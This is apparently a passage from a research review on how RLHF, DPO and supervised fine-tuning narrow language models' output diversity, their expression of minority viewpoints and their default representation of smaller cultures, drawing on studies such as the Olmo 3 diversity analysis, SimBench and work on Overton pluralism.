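Reward gaps between opinions can arise from the way developers combine ratings. Standard RLHF pools the judgments of many raters into one reward model. As Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, explain, that model usually assumes that

share of raters who prefer A to B = exp(reward of A) / [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)].

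The gap in reward is then the natural logarithm of the ratio between the sizes of the two groups of raters. A gap of 1, as in the example above, corresponds to a split of 73% to 27%. A split of 51% to 49% gives a gap of only 0.04, which has little effect if the penalty is strong but a large effect if it is weak. The next table shows how often a model would express the minority's view if it initially expressed each view half the time.

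| Split among raters | *β* = 1 | *β* = 10 | *β* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% to 49% | 49% | 40% | 2% |
| 55% to 45% | 45% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 60% to 40% | 40% | 2% | almost 0% |

At *β* = 1 the model reproduces the split among the raters. Xiao and colleagues tested values equivalent to 1, 2 and 10, while GX-Chen and colleagues give a penalty equivalent to *β* = 1,000 as an example of a weak penalty. At that value, the model would almost never express the minority's view, even if the majority were only 51%.

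A pooled reward also can't show why raters are split. They may split 51% to 49% because the answers are about equally good and each rater is nearly indifferent, or because half of them firmly hold one view and half the other. The reward gap is 0.04 in both cases, and it counts in training as a small difference in quality.

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model practically disregards minority preferences. They show that it can occur even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, because the starting model's bias carries over. If 40% of raters prefer a view that the starting model expresses only 10% of the time, training at *β* = 1 lowers the view's share to about 7%.

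To see how skewed starting models are, the researchers sampled pairs of answers from two small models and compared the probabilities within each pair. One answer was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. But these probabilities were for whole texts, and a longer text is usually less probable because it has more tokens. Many different texts can also express the same view, so the experiment doesn't show that the models had almost stopped expressing any particular view.

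SFT has no reward, so none of this applies to it directly. When the training data contains one example answer per prompt, a model reaches the lowest possible error by giving that answer every time. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety at this stage to models neglecting rare patterns in the examples and forgetting some of what they learned in pretraining.

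### Three routes from one base model

The open Olmo 3 models make it possible to see how much each stage contributes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed the 7-billion-parameter version along three routes:

- Think, the reasoning model, goes through SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other reasoning models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers.
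- Instruct goes through the same three stages, but its SFT starts from Think's SFT version and uses answers from a wider range of models, without the reasoning.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It has six versions, with rewards for math, code, following precise instructions or a general mixture.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks at a temperature of 0.6, and removed any reasoning before comparing the answers. They used four measures of diversity. Lexical diversity counts distinct words and phrases, adjusted for length. Semantic diversity is the average distance between answers after another model turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers also used these distances to calculate an effective number of different answers, between 1 and 16. For logical diversity,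 a classifier labels whether pairs of answers imply or contradict each other. A score near 0 means that the answers imply each other, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreement.

The table shows how semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over all 15 tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
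| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct end with similar diversity but lose it at different stages. The study attributes Think's steep early loss to its narrow data, since all of its SFT answers came from two models. This early loss left little diversity for DPO to remove. Instruct's SFT stage started from the narrowed Think model but regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Its more varied examples probably explain the recovery, although the further training itself may have helped. DPO then removed much of the regained diversity.

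The averages combine tasks that showed different patterns. Much of Instruct's loss during DPO came from summaries, math and code. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, Instruct lost 65% of its semantic diversity in SFT and 11 points more in DPO. Think lost 75% in SFT, and both models finished 78% below the base model. So in this family, most of the narrowing on value-laden questions happened during SFT, and the mathematics of reward training directly explains only a small part of it. The mathematics may also explain some of the narrowing during SFT, because the SFT answers came from other tuned models, whose own reward training may already have narrowed their answers.

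RL-Zero kept 95% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, probably because most of its rewards were for things such as correct sums and working code, which do not favor one opinion over another. This result may look like a counterexample to the theory, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, and without one the theory predicts that only the highest-reward answers will remain. The exact formula applies only when the penalty is on, as Lambert notes in course slides on RLHF.

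But reinforcement learning did not preserve variety on every task. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, semantic diversity fell by roughly half in three of the six RL-Zero versions. One of the three was trained with rewards for code, so the losses can't all come from rewarding the task being tested. RL-Zero also improved quality much less than Think did. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of school-math problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think, and a judge model rated their stories about as good as the base model's.

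The researchers also tested whether Think's answers are more alike because it reasons before answering. They made the model answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning section. On PRISM, semantic diversity barely changed, from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights and that removing the reasoning doesn't restore diversity on any task. But on one set of summaries, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Those summaries also got much worse, so the added variety may have been largely mistakes.

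### Removing wrong answers or narrowing among right ones

A loss of variety can be an improvement. If a base model writes 16 programs for the same task and 13 fail in different ways, a tuned model that writes 16 working programs will probably score lower on diversity.

The Olmo 3 study used six tasks with checkable answers to separate this kind of quality control from real narrowing. It measured semantic diversity both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. A fall in the second measure means the correct answers have become more alike.

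The results varied by task. On IFEval, where the model must follow precise instructions about things like format, the study attributes 83.4% of the lost diversity to real narrowing. These instructions leave the content open, so many different answers can be correct. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, 38% was real narrowing and the rest came from removing wrong programs. The share was 57% to 64% for math and below 10% for HumanEval, another programming test. Subtracting the study's published averages gives higher shares for Think, about 95% on IFEval and 65% on MBPP. The exact figures therefore depend on the method of calculation, but the share is higher on IFEval than on MBPP either way.

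When a model gives a narrower range of correct answers, sampling it repeatedly helps less. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised the base model's score on school-math problems by 24 points, but Think's by only 0.4. Think had less to gain because it was already right far more often, but its samples were also so alike that they added almost no information.

PRISM's questions have no answer key, so the researchers couldn't split its 78% loss in this way. A judge model preferred Think's answers to the base model's about 94% of the time, which suggests that many of the base model's answers were poor. A rambling or irrelevant answer counts as different from the others even if it expresses no view, so some of the 78% is probably a loss of bad text rather than of perspectives.

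### Base models can converge too

The variety of a base model's answers also depends on its prompt. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn during pretraining to converge, and that tuning reveals and strengthens this tendency rather than creating it.

The researchers asked three base models for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When the prompt was only the start of a sentence introducing a metaphor, the answers varied, and Llama 3.1 8B compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. They then put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same sentence to imitate an assistant. With this addition, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. Olmo 3 7B called time a thief in 85% of its answers, and Qwen3 8B in 76%.

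They also fine-tuned the base version of Llama on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other subjects. The model again developed favorite comparisons for most of the five topics, though none of these comparisons appeared in the training data. Adding a single example of the model's existing favorite raised that favorite's share of answers to between 48% and 92% across topics. Adding a single implausible comparison, such as "Time is a sandwich", had no such effect, and the model still called time a river in 48% of answers.

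This is good evidence that SFT can bring out a preference the base model already has, but weaker evidence that SFT can't introduce one. The model did learn the sandwich example when the researchers repeated it five to seven times, and commercial training sets contain far more examples, many of which may repeat the same stance. Metaphors about time are also an easy case, because most English speakers know the clichés. The most common comparison sometimes changed between the base model and its tuned versions, so tuning can at least affect which of several latent preferences is strongest.

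The results also make comparisons like the one on Olmo 3 harder to interpret. A base model's answers may vary partly because its prompt leaves open what kind of text it is continuing, such as a poem, a forum post or a school essay, while a tuned model nearly always writes as an assistant. Some of the measured drop in variety may therefore come from the tuned model writing as fewer kinds of speaker.

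### Less variety without less knowledge

Fortier and colleagues got base models to give fewer different answers without changing their weights. The models still held everything they had learned, so a low diversity score alone is not enough to show that knowledge is missing.

In the Olmo 3 study, the tuned Think model kept only 30% of the base model's semantic diversity on school-math problems. Yet every model tested solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. The base model could already solve nearly all of them, and tuning made it do so more reliably and in fewer ways.

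On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, less variety went with fewer correct answers, by contrast. The base model gave a correct answer at least once in 16 tries for 28.5% of the questions, compared with 19.3% for Think and 19.6% for Instruct. The RL-Zero versions stayed between 27.5% and 30.6%. The study attributes the drop to models converging on the misconception that a question was designed to test. As with rare facts, though, 16 samples are too few to show that a model can no longer give the correct answer.

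For opinions, the scores may not measure the right kind of variety. The table gives all four measures for PRISM, using the math version to represent RL-Zero.

| Measure | Base | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Semantic diversity | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.393 |
| Effective number of answers | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Logical diversity | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

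The tuned models' answers were more varied in wording but closer in meaning. Yet Think's answers contradicted one another almost as much as the base model's did. The researchers couldn't tell whether the answers took different sides or the model was inconsistent. The semantic score doesn't show which, because essays for and against the same policy share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they may seem close in meaning.

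The study acknowledges that its measures can detect when a model's answers have narrowed, but not which perspectives were lost. A model could keep a high score while dropping one group's view entirely, or get a low score while still expressing the main positions. Identifying the lost perspectives would require labeling the position each answer takes and testing steerability, or how faithfully the model expresses a given view when asked.

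## Can tuned models still express minority viewpoints?

Opinion surveys record how each group in a population answered, so comparing a model's answers with them can show whose views the model has stopped expressing, which a diversity score can't. These comparisons suggest that tuning can shift a model's default answers towards some groups and away from others. Default answers don't show whether the model can still express the other views on request. In one experiment, training towards a single side nearly eliminated that ability on multiple-choice questions, but the model could still argue for the other side in its own words.

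### Opinion surveys before and after tuning

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models and compared the results with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. They treated the probability that a model gave each option as its distribution of opinion. They then calculated how many steps along the scale of options the probability would have to move, on average, to match a group's answers:

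agreement = 1 − average steps / (number of options − 1).

A perfect match scores 1. The table compares davinci, a base version of GPT-3, with text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model tuned with human feedback. OpenAI did not fully describe how it trained these models, so they may differ in more than the tuning.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
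| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Agreement fell for every group, but most for very conservative and low-income Americans. The base model matched very conservative people slightly better than very liberal ones, while the tuned model matched them clearly worse. A tuned model from another developer, AI21 Labs, stayed close to its base model, so tuning does not always cause this shift.

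The general fall in agreement is harder to interpret, because a model can score higher by spreading its probability across the options. Suppose a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options. A model that always gives the group's favorite answer scores 0.67, while a model that has no information about the group and gives each option 25% scores 0.83. text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, so it was bound to score low. Among the base models, ada, OpenAI's smallest, had the highest score for every group in the table. Most other models came closer to a group's opinions when told to answer as a member of it, but ada did not, which suggests that its high scores came from spreading its answers rather than from having learned what people think.

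A newer benchmark, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), corrects for this. It combines 20 surveys and behavioral experiments and scores models so that an even spread over the options gets 0 on average and a perfect match gets 100. The best of 45 models scored 40.8. Above 10 billion parameters, tuned models generally did better than their base models.

The tuned models' advantage depended on how much people disagreed. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed, and lowered them on questions where opinion was most divided. Gains turned to losses at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of about 76% to 24% on a two-option question. Hu and colleagues estimate that the narrower spread of tuned models' answers lowered their scores by 1.7 points on average, while tuning's other effects raised them by 6.5.

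The scoring partly explains both ends of this pattern. When people split evenly, a base model that spreads its probability evenly because it doesn't know the answer will be nearly right. When 95% agree, a tuned model that ignores the other 5% loses very little. The benchmark is therefore better at detecting when a model has lost a large minority's view than a small one's. Also, the base models' answers were read directly from their probabilities, while the tuned models stated percentages in words, so the comparison tests how well a tuned model can estimate opinion, not which opinion it gives by default.

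### Several views in one answer

People seldom ask chatbots survey questions. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touch on politics, policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% ask whom or what to vote for. Users more often ask, for example, where candidates stand on an issue. For them, the views an answer describes matter more than the option the model would choose on a survey.

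*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many distinct views tuned models cover in their answers, using 1,208 Americans, 60 value-laden questions and eight models. The researchers sorted participants into groups with distinct views, based on their votes on one another's written opinions. An answer covers a view if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for representing their perspective. A model's score is the average share of views that its answers cover. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six views, so an answer covering two of them would score 0.33.

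The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. An answer that covered only one view would score 0.17, so a typical answer satisfied the holders of roughly two views out of six. The score was still only 0.69 when a view counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it.

People with more common views also felt left out. When the researchers weighted each view by the number of people who held it, seven of the eight models scored lower than an answer that satisfied only the largest group would have. Low scores may therefore reflect bland answers that fully satisfy nobody, as well as the omission of rarer views. A model can also appear neutral without covering many views, by giving one centrist answer. Among seven models that another study had rated for political slant, the more neutral ones tended to cover fewer views, though seven is too few to establish a trend.

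The study tested no base models, so it can't show whether tuning reduced coverage. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that much of the reported loss of diversity is harmless, partly because tuned models write longer answers that combine the content of several base-model answers. A view that a base model gives in one answer out of 20 could then appear as a paragraph in every tuned answer, which would make it easier to find. But this helps only if the combined answer includes the view, and the low coverage scores suggest that many views are left out.

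A model's default stance also depends on the wording of the question. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that replacing one contested term with another reversed the stance of open-weight models in 16.9% of comparisons, and of three closed models in 4.2%. A user's stated ideology influenced the models' stances more than any other personal detail. A user who mentions holding a minority view may therefore hear more about it, but possibly less about other views. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), models covered fewer views when given the user's own belief.

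### Training a model towards one side

To find out whether tuning can also make a view harder to elicit on request, Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a disagreement and measured what happened to the other. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions. One question, for example, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The two actions represent opposite ends, or poles, of one of six cultural dimensions:

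- deference to authority or equal standing
- individual choice or loyalty to a group
- predictability or tolerance of uncertainty
- competition or care for others
- long-term or short-term benefits
- enjoyment or restraint

The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each pole, for 12 runs per model. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama 3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They kept all questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the questions on other topics.

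At intervals during training, the models answered the held-out questions under three kinds of prompt. The researchers presented the two actions in both orders and took the action with the higher average probability as the model's choice.

- *Default collapse* is the share of questions on which the model chooses the trained side when the prompt favors neither.
- *Steerability* is the share on which it follows both sides when told to. It must choose the individualist action when the prompt insists on individualism and the collectivist action when the prompt insists on collectivism, so a model that always picks the same side scores zero.
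- *Recognition* is the share on which it can tell which action matches each side's principle. The prompt states that it is not asking for the model's own preference.

The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1. Its default starts at about 50% by design, because the researchers trained copies in both directions.

| Stage | Default collapse | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
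| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After retraining on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

All three models chose the trained side by default on nearly every question early in the first pass through the data, but their steerability took longer to disappear. Llama's had fallen to 27% after 48 training steps and was below 1% by the end, after about 1,300 to 1,500 steps. The results were almost the same for work and family, so the models had learned to favor a value in general, not just particular answers.

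The DPO runs show that a model can remain steerable after its default collapses. The default collapsed almost completely at every strength of the KL penalty. Steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty but fell below 25% with the weakest.

RLHF can turn a modest majority into a nearly uniform default, as the theory of reward training predicts. Under the weakest penalty, Llama chose the trained side on 92% of questions when all the preference labels favored that side, on 93% when three quarters did, and on 70% when 55% did.

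The loss was much milder when models answered in their own words. A judge model rated how far each answer favoured a given side on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on that side. After SFT, Llama's default answers averaged 6.1 towards the trained side. When told to take the opposing side, it averaged 5.1 towards that side, down from 6.3 before training. At one point in training, it picked the trained option on almost every multiple-choice question, whichever side the prompt requested, but could still argue for the other side in prose. GPT-4.1 mini's written answers stayed highly steerable until near the end of its SFT run, when their steerability declined.

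Written answers after RLHF also complicate the claim that stronger training pressure does more damage. They were less steerable after training with some of the strongest KL penalties, which limit how far a model moves from its starting point, than with the weakest. Some of these models may not have been working properly. Models in one group assigned only 13% of their probability to the two answer letters on average, so their multiple-choice scores are also unreliable.

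### Unable or unwilling

A model that doesn't take the opposing side may be unable to identify the answer that side calls for, or it may identify that answer but give the other one. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures, and use the recognition test to separate them. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed the recognition test, and only a smaller set fitted the "won't" pattern.

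The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama models only to identify which action matches a stated principle, using both sides' principles and never telling the models to adopt a view. Steerability nevertheless rose from near zero to 95%, and the models still chose the originally trained side on 90% of questions by default. In two of the 12 runs, this share fell to 74% and 35%.

Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice on a closely related task rather than from restored recognition, and the experiment doesn't prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability.

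The models may also have retained more knowledge of the other side than their test results suggest. One-sided training could have taught them to pick the trained action whenever they were given two options, regardless of the question. They would then fail both the recognition and steering tests but could still argue for the other side in prose, as Llama did. Retraining on questions where either option could be correct would remove this tendency.

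A second experiment weakens the evidence for a link between recognition and steerability. It repeated the SFT runs with poll questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans take opposite sides. Before this training, Llama gave the liberal answer on 82% of the questions and could follow both sides on only 46%. One-sided training lowered steerability to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Retraining on recognition still raised steerability to 66%, well above the initial 46%.

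### From one-sided training to released models

Dierking and colleagues say their experiments are not meant to describe released models. They deliberately rewarded one side of one disagreement at a time, whereas developers train for many aims at once, often including following instructions from users who disagree. GPT-4.1 mini had already been through OpenAI's own post-training and was still highly steerable on everyday values when the experiment began, so ordinary tuning can leave steerability largely intact.

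Comparisons of released models nonetheless show some loss. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. Each model had to predict the next answer from examples, such as one person's answers to several survey questions, without being told which view to take. Tuned models were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On general tasks, such as benchmark questions, they were less accurate in only 2 of 24 comparisons and more accurate in 8.

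The drop in accuracy was sometimes small, such as 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points on individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll. But two of the tuned models had become much more confident in their wrong predictions. The typical probability that Gemma assigned to a person's real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%, while Llama's barely changed. A tuned model may thus predict a person's most likely opinion almost as well as its base model while giving the alternatives almost no probability.

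Models also represent some groups less accurately than others. Hu and colleagues found that leading tuned models scored 9.9 points lower when predicting the opinions of groups defined by religious practice than when predicting those of the general population. For groups defined by gender, the gap was 1.2 points. These gaps are probably larger than usual because the researchers picked questions on which groups differ most. They did not report the same gaps for base models.

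The best evidence that released models can argue for opposing views comes from tests with paired prompts. Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposite political perspectives and compares the answers. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* describes a 2025 version with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, in which AI graders checked whether both answers were equally thorough, acknowledged counterarguments and engaged with the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides evenly in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. Fortune (2025) reported 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic's figure for its Claude 5.5 models was 99% by October 2026. The site also ran its own small test, in which an outside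 judge model found two of the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs.

These results are encouraging for the two main camps in US politics, but each camp has tens of millions of supporters, so the results are little evidence about views that few people hold. A model can also score well on even-handedness by arguing both sides equally badly. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that there is no consensus on how to measure political bias.

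Tuned models are less likely to express positions further from the mainstream. *POW* (2025) mapped the range of political positions that models would argue for when assigned a role. Most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for ones that combine right-wing economics with social liberalism. However, the range widened in Meta's Llama models between versions 2 and 4. Because the study didn't separate refusal from inability, it can't show whether the models had lost the ability to make these arguments or had learned not to make them.

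### When a narrow default is useful

When a model knows nothing about the user, a narrow default can be a sensible starting point. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. There is also a case for leaving false or harmful views out of ordinary answers. Santurkar and colleagues point out that matching a group's opinions more closely is not always desirable, for instance if those opinions are racist.

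It is hard to write a rule that excludes such views but protects legitimate minority ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. A popular falsehood could pass the second test, and a small religious community's view of marriage might fail both. The researchers avoided much of the problem with popular falsehoods by choosing questions that facts alone can't settle.

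The case for a narrow default is weaker when a user explicitly asks for another view. A novelist may need a convincing extremist, and a public-health researcher may need to predict how people who believe a vaccine rumor will respond to a leaflet. The best models in *SimBench* often predicted answers to surveys of conspiracy beliefs less accurately than a uniform guess would. Hu and colleagues suspect that alignment training is partly responsible, but they don't report base models' scores on those surveys. Greater steerability also has risks, because a model that readily adopts any view can reinforce a user's existing beliefs or write propaganda.

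Steerability also can't fully make up for narrow default answers, because users have to know that a view exists before they can ask for it. A student who has never heard of restorative justice, for example, won't ask an assistant to discuss prison sentences from that perspective.

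## What happens to knowledge of smaller cultures and traditions?

Recalling facts about a custom, mentioning it unprompted and representing the range of views within a culture are separate abilities, and tuning could affect each differently. A model may be able to describe what Tibetan families eat at Losar, their New Year, but still not mention the festival when someone in Lhasa asks for winter party ideas. It may also describe Losar accurately but, when told to answer as various Tibetans, give all of them the same opinion on religion.

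There is little direct evidence on any of the three. Most studies of culture test only tuned models. Harmon and colleagues measured heavy forgetting on "culture" benchmarks, but those benchmarks were about sports and films.

### Knowledge that appears when the prompt names a country

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is. It answered "orange", as an American might. When the question specified Japan, it correctly answered "green". The model contained the local fact, but asking in Japanese was not enough to elicit it.

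They tested this more widely with questions about Turkey, Russia, France, Bangladesh and the United States. Each question had one American option and one from another country. Some asked which name or home city was most likely the user's, and others asked about food, festivals and customs. The researchers compared questions in the local language that named no country with English questions that began, for example, "I live in Turkey". Naming the country usually raised the share of local answers by more than 10 points, and by 68 points for Aya 8B in Bengali, although Aya's developers built it to be multilingual. The gap was smaller in larger models, at 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for Gemma 2 27B.

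The researchers also tried steering, which adjusts a model's internal states and which other researchers used on Arabic dialects. The table shows the share of the tuned Gemma 2 9B's answers that were local.

| Type of question | No country named | Steering | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Food, traditions and laws | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench (customs) | 75% | 77% | 86% |

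The largest gaps are on the easiest questions. When the prompt names Turkey as the user's country, choosing Istanbul over Chicago takes only basic geography. Without a named country, the "local" answer is partly a guess, since someone writing in French may live in Senegal or Quebec. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions when the prompt named no country, which seems reasonable.

With only two options, a model could also succeed by avoiding the American one, so the researchers repeated the test with five options, each from a different country. The model chose the local answer 22% to 42% of the time when the prompt named no country and 84% to 91% of the time when it named one. This is good evidence that models know many things about large, well-documented countries that they don't offer by default, but weak evidence about small traditions, which the test did not cover.

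Naming a country in the prompt also made the models' answers more alike, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated them as stereotypical more often. The researchers gave five tuned models 24 open-ended requests, such as for a local recipe or a bedtime story, and sampled 30 answers to each. Steering kept Gemma's answers more varied but didn't always bring out the right culture. When steered towards Bangladesh and asked for a traditional dance, Gemma described Bharatanatyam, which it correctly placed in southern India. When steered towards Turkey, it described the dabke, a dance of the Levant.

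One of the seven models in the main test, Llama 3.1 8B, was an untuned base model, but Veselovsky and colleagues did not analyse whether tuning had widened the gap. Their results show that context matters but do not show that tuning made it necessary.

### What models leave out

Measuring what a model fails to mention is harder than checking its answers. According to *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), researchers studying religion in language models have mostly counted stereotypes and refusals. They have rarely checked whether models mention religion when someone wants advice on an everyday ethical problem, where many believers would expect it.

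*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) examined model-generated stories about three kinds of ritual in four Indian states. Hindu rituals were significantly over-represented in every state. Prompts that encouraged diversity barely changed this in Rajasthan, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. In Odisha, where tribal peoples make up 22% of the population, the same prompts produced more stories about other religions, many of which explicitly described tribal rituals. The model therefore had at least some knowledge of these rituals but left them out by default, though counting the stories doesn't show whether it described the rituals correctly.

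Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared what models mention with what a web search finds. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including historical events and public figures from 12 countries, and worded each request in 200 ways. A program split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. If *p* is the share of all claims that fall in one group, the diversity score is

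exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*),

where the sum runs over all groups. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If one claim accounts for 85% of the total and the other three for 5% each, the score is only about 1.8.

GPT-5 had the highest average diversity score of the models, at 2,621. The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, or 18.7% more, and the researchers consider this a lower bound. Models gave more varied answers when they could read search results first than when they answered without them, but the search results themselves were still more varied.

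The study was partly a response to fears of "knowledge collapse", in which people rely on models and so encounter an ever narrower range of ideas. But it found that diversity rose between late 2022 and 2025 in every model family except Qwen. Some of the largest gains came with Gemma 3, whose tuned versions recall the areas of far fewer places than their base models do. A model can evidently make more varied claims than earlier models and still be worse than its base model at recalling exact facts.

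The score also does not test whether claims are true. A false claim adds as much diversity as a true one, which may help explain why small models scored higher than large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that large models memorize more, which narrows the range of what they write.

The researchers matched the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language to see whose knowledge the models reflected. The claims reflected the English article significantly more for five of the countries and the local one more for none. The prompts were in English, so the result might differ for someone asking in Russian or Hindi.

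Wright and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show whether tuning narrowed or widened the range of claims. They also chose only country-specific topics with a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article, which excludes most small traditions.

### One answer for a whole population

Developers sometimes fine-tune models on survey data so that they represent a country's values better. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) found that this brought six models' answers closer to people's answers overall but removed most of the variation between people.

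The researchers used 31 questions from the World Values Survey and the answers of 80 people in each of 14 countries. For each person, they gave a model details such as country, age, sex, social class and education, and asked it to answer as that person. They then trained each model for one pass on the answers of 20 people per country, about 24,000 examples, and repeated the test on people who were not in the training data.

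After alignment fine-tuning, every model's answers agreed more with those of real people, by up to 11.9 points out of 100. But the answers the models gave when simulating people from different countries became much more alike. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, real people from different countries scored 37.9. The models scored 17.5 to 31.2 before fine-tuning and 3.9 to 10.0 after it.

The next table shows the average number of different answers each model gave to a question, and how often its answer was the most common one among people.

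| Model | Distinct answers: before | after | Most common human answer: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.48 | 1.07 | 41% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.06 | 1.51 | 41% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.31 | 1.65 | 42% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.66 | 1.06 | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.39 | 1.42 | 39% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.64 | 1.19 | 40% | 55% |
| People | 3.61 | – | 50% | – |

Most questions had two to four options, so people collectively chose nearly every option. After training, several models gave almost everyone the same answer.

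One question asked how often the person attends religious services and offered seven options. The most common option accounted for 39% of people's answers, and the trained models mostly converged on it. But a version of Qwen3 trained without the American and Australian answers settled on an option that only 6% of people had chosen. When asked how much they trust people of other nationalities, most people answered "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" for every simulated person. The models became much more consistent, but only somewhat more likely to give the most common answer. None scored above 58% in the last column of the table, where a model that always gave the most common answer would score 100%.

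The method may exaggerate the collapse. The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, so a model that put 60% on one option and 40% on another would count as giving only one answer. Age, class and education also predict opinions poorly, so the best single guess may well be the same for most people in a country. Sampling answers or reading the probabilities directly would show how much variety remained.

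The paper also overstates the harm to one minority. It reports that fine-tuning worsened results for the worst-represented group in Nigeria across all model families. But with the full training data, three of the six models got slightly better at predicting this group's answers. All six got worse only when the training data left out the United States and Australia.

*Aligned but Flattened* is limited as evidence of what alignment fine-tuning does to a base model, mainly because most of its starting models had already been tuned. It sometimes calls them "base" models, but five of the six have names that mark them as tuned to follow instructions. The name of the sixth, Qwen3 4B, doesn't show whether it was. For at least five models, the experiment therefore measures the effect of a second round of tuning. The models gave few distinct answers before this round, which could be due to their developers'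 own tuning, to pretraining or to the use of only the most probable answer.

Studies that include real base models don't show a consistent pattern. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models put a culture's norms or an individual's preferences first when the two conflict. Tuning moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards individual preferences, but moved Mistral and DeepSeek towards cultural norms. In *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025), training on World Values Survey data improved the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on later tasks but made the tuned version worse. Both versions gave fewer invalid answers afterwards, so the base model may have improved because it followed the format better, not because it understood cultures better.

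Training a model for a region also does not guarantee that it learns the region's customs. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that fine-tuning for Indian users did not reliably improve models' knowledge of Indian customs, which remained weaker than their knowledge of American ones.

### Tibetan medicine, Ayurveda and Igbo culture

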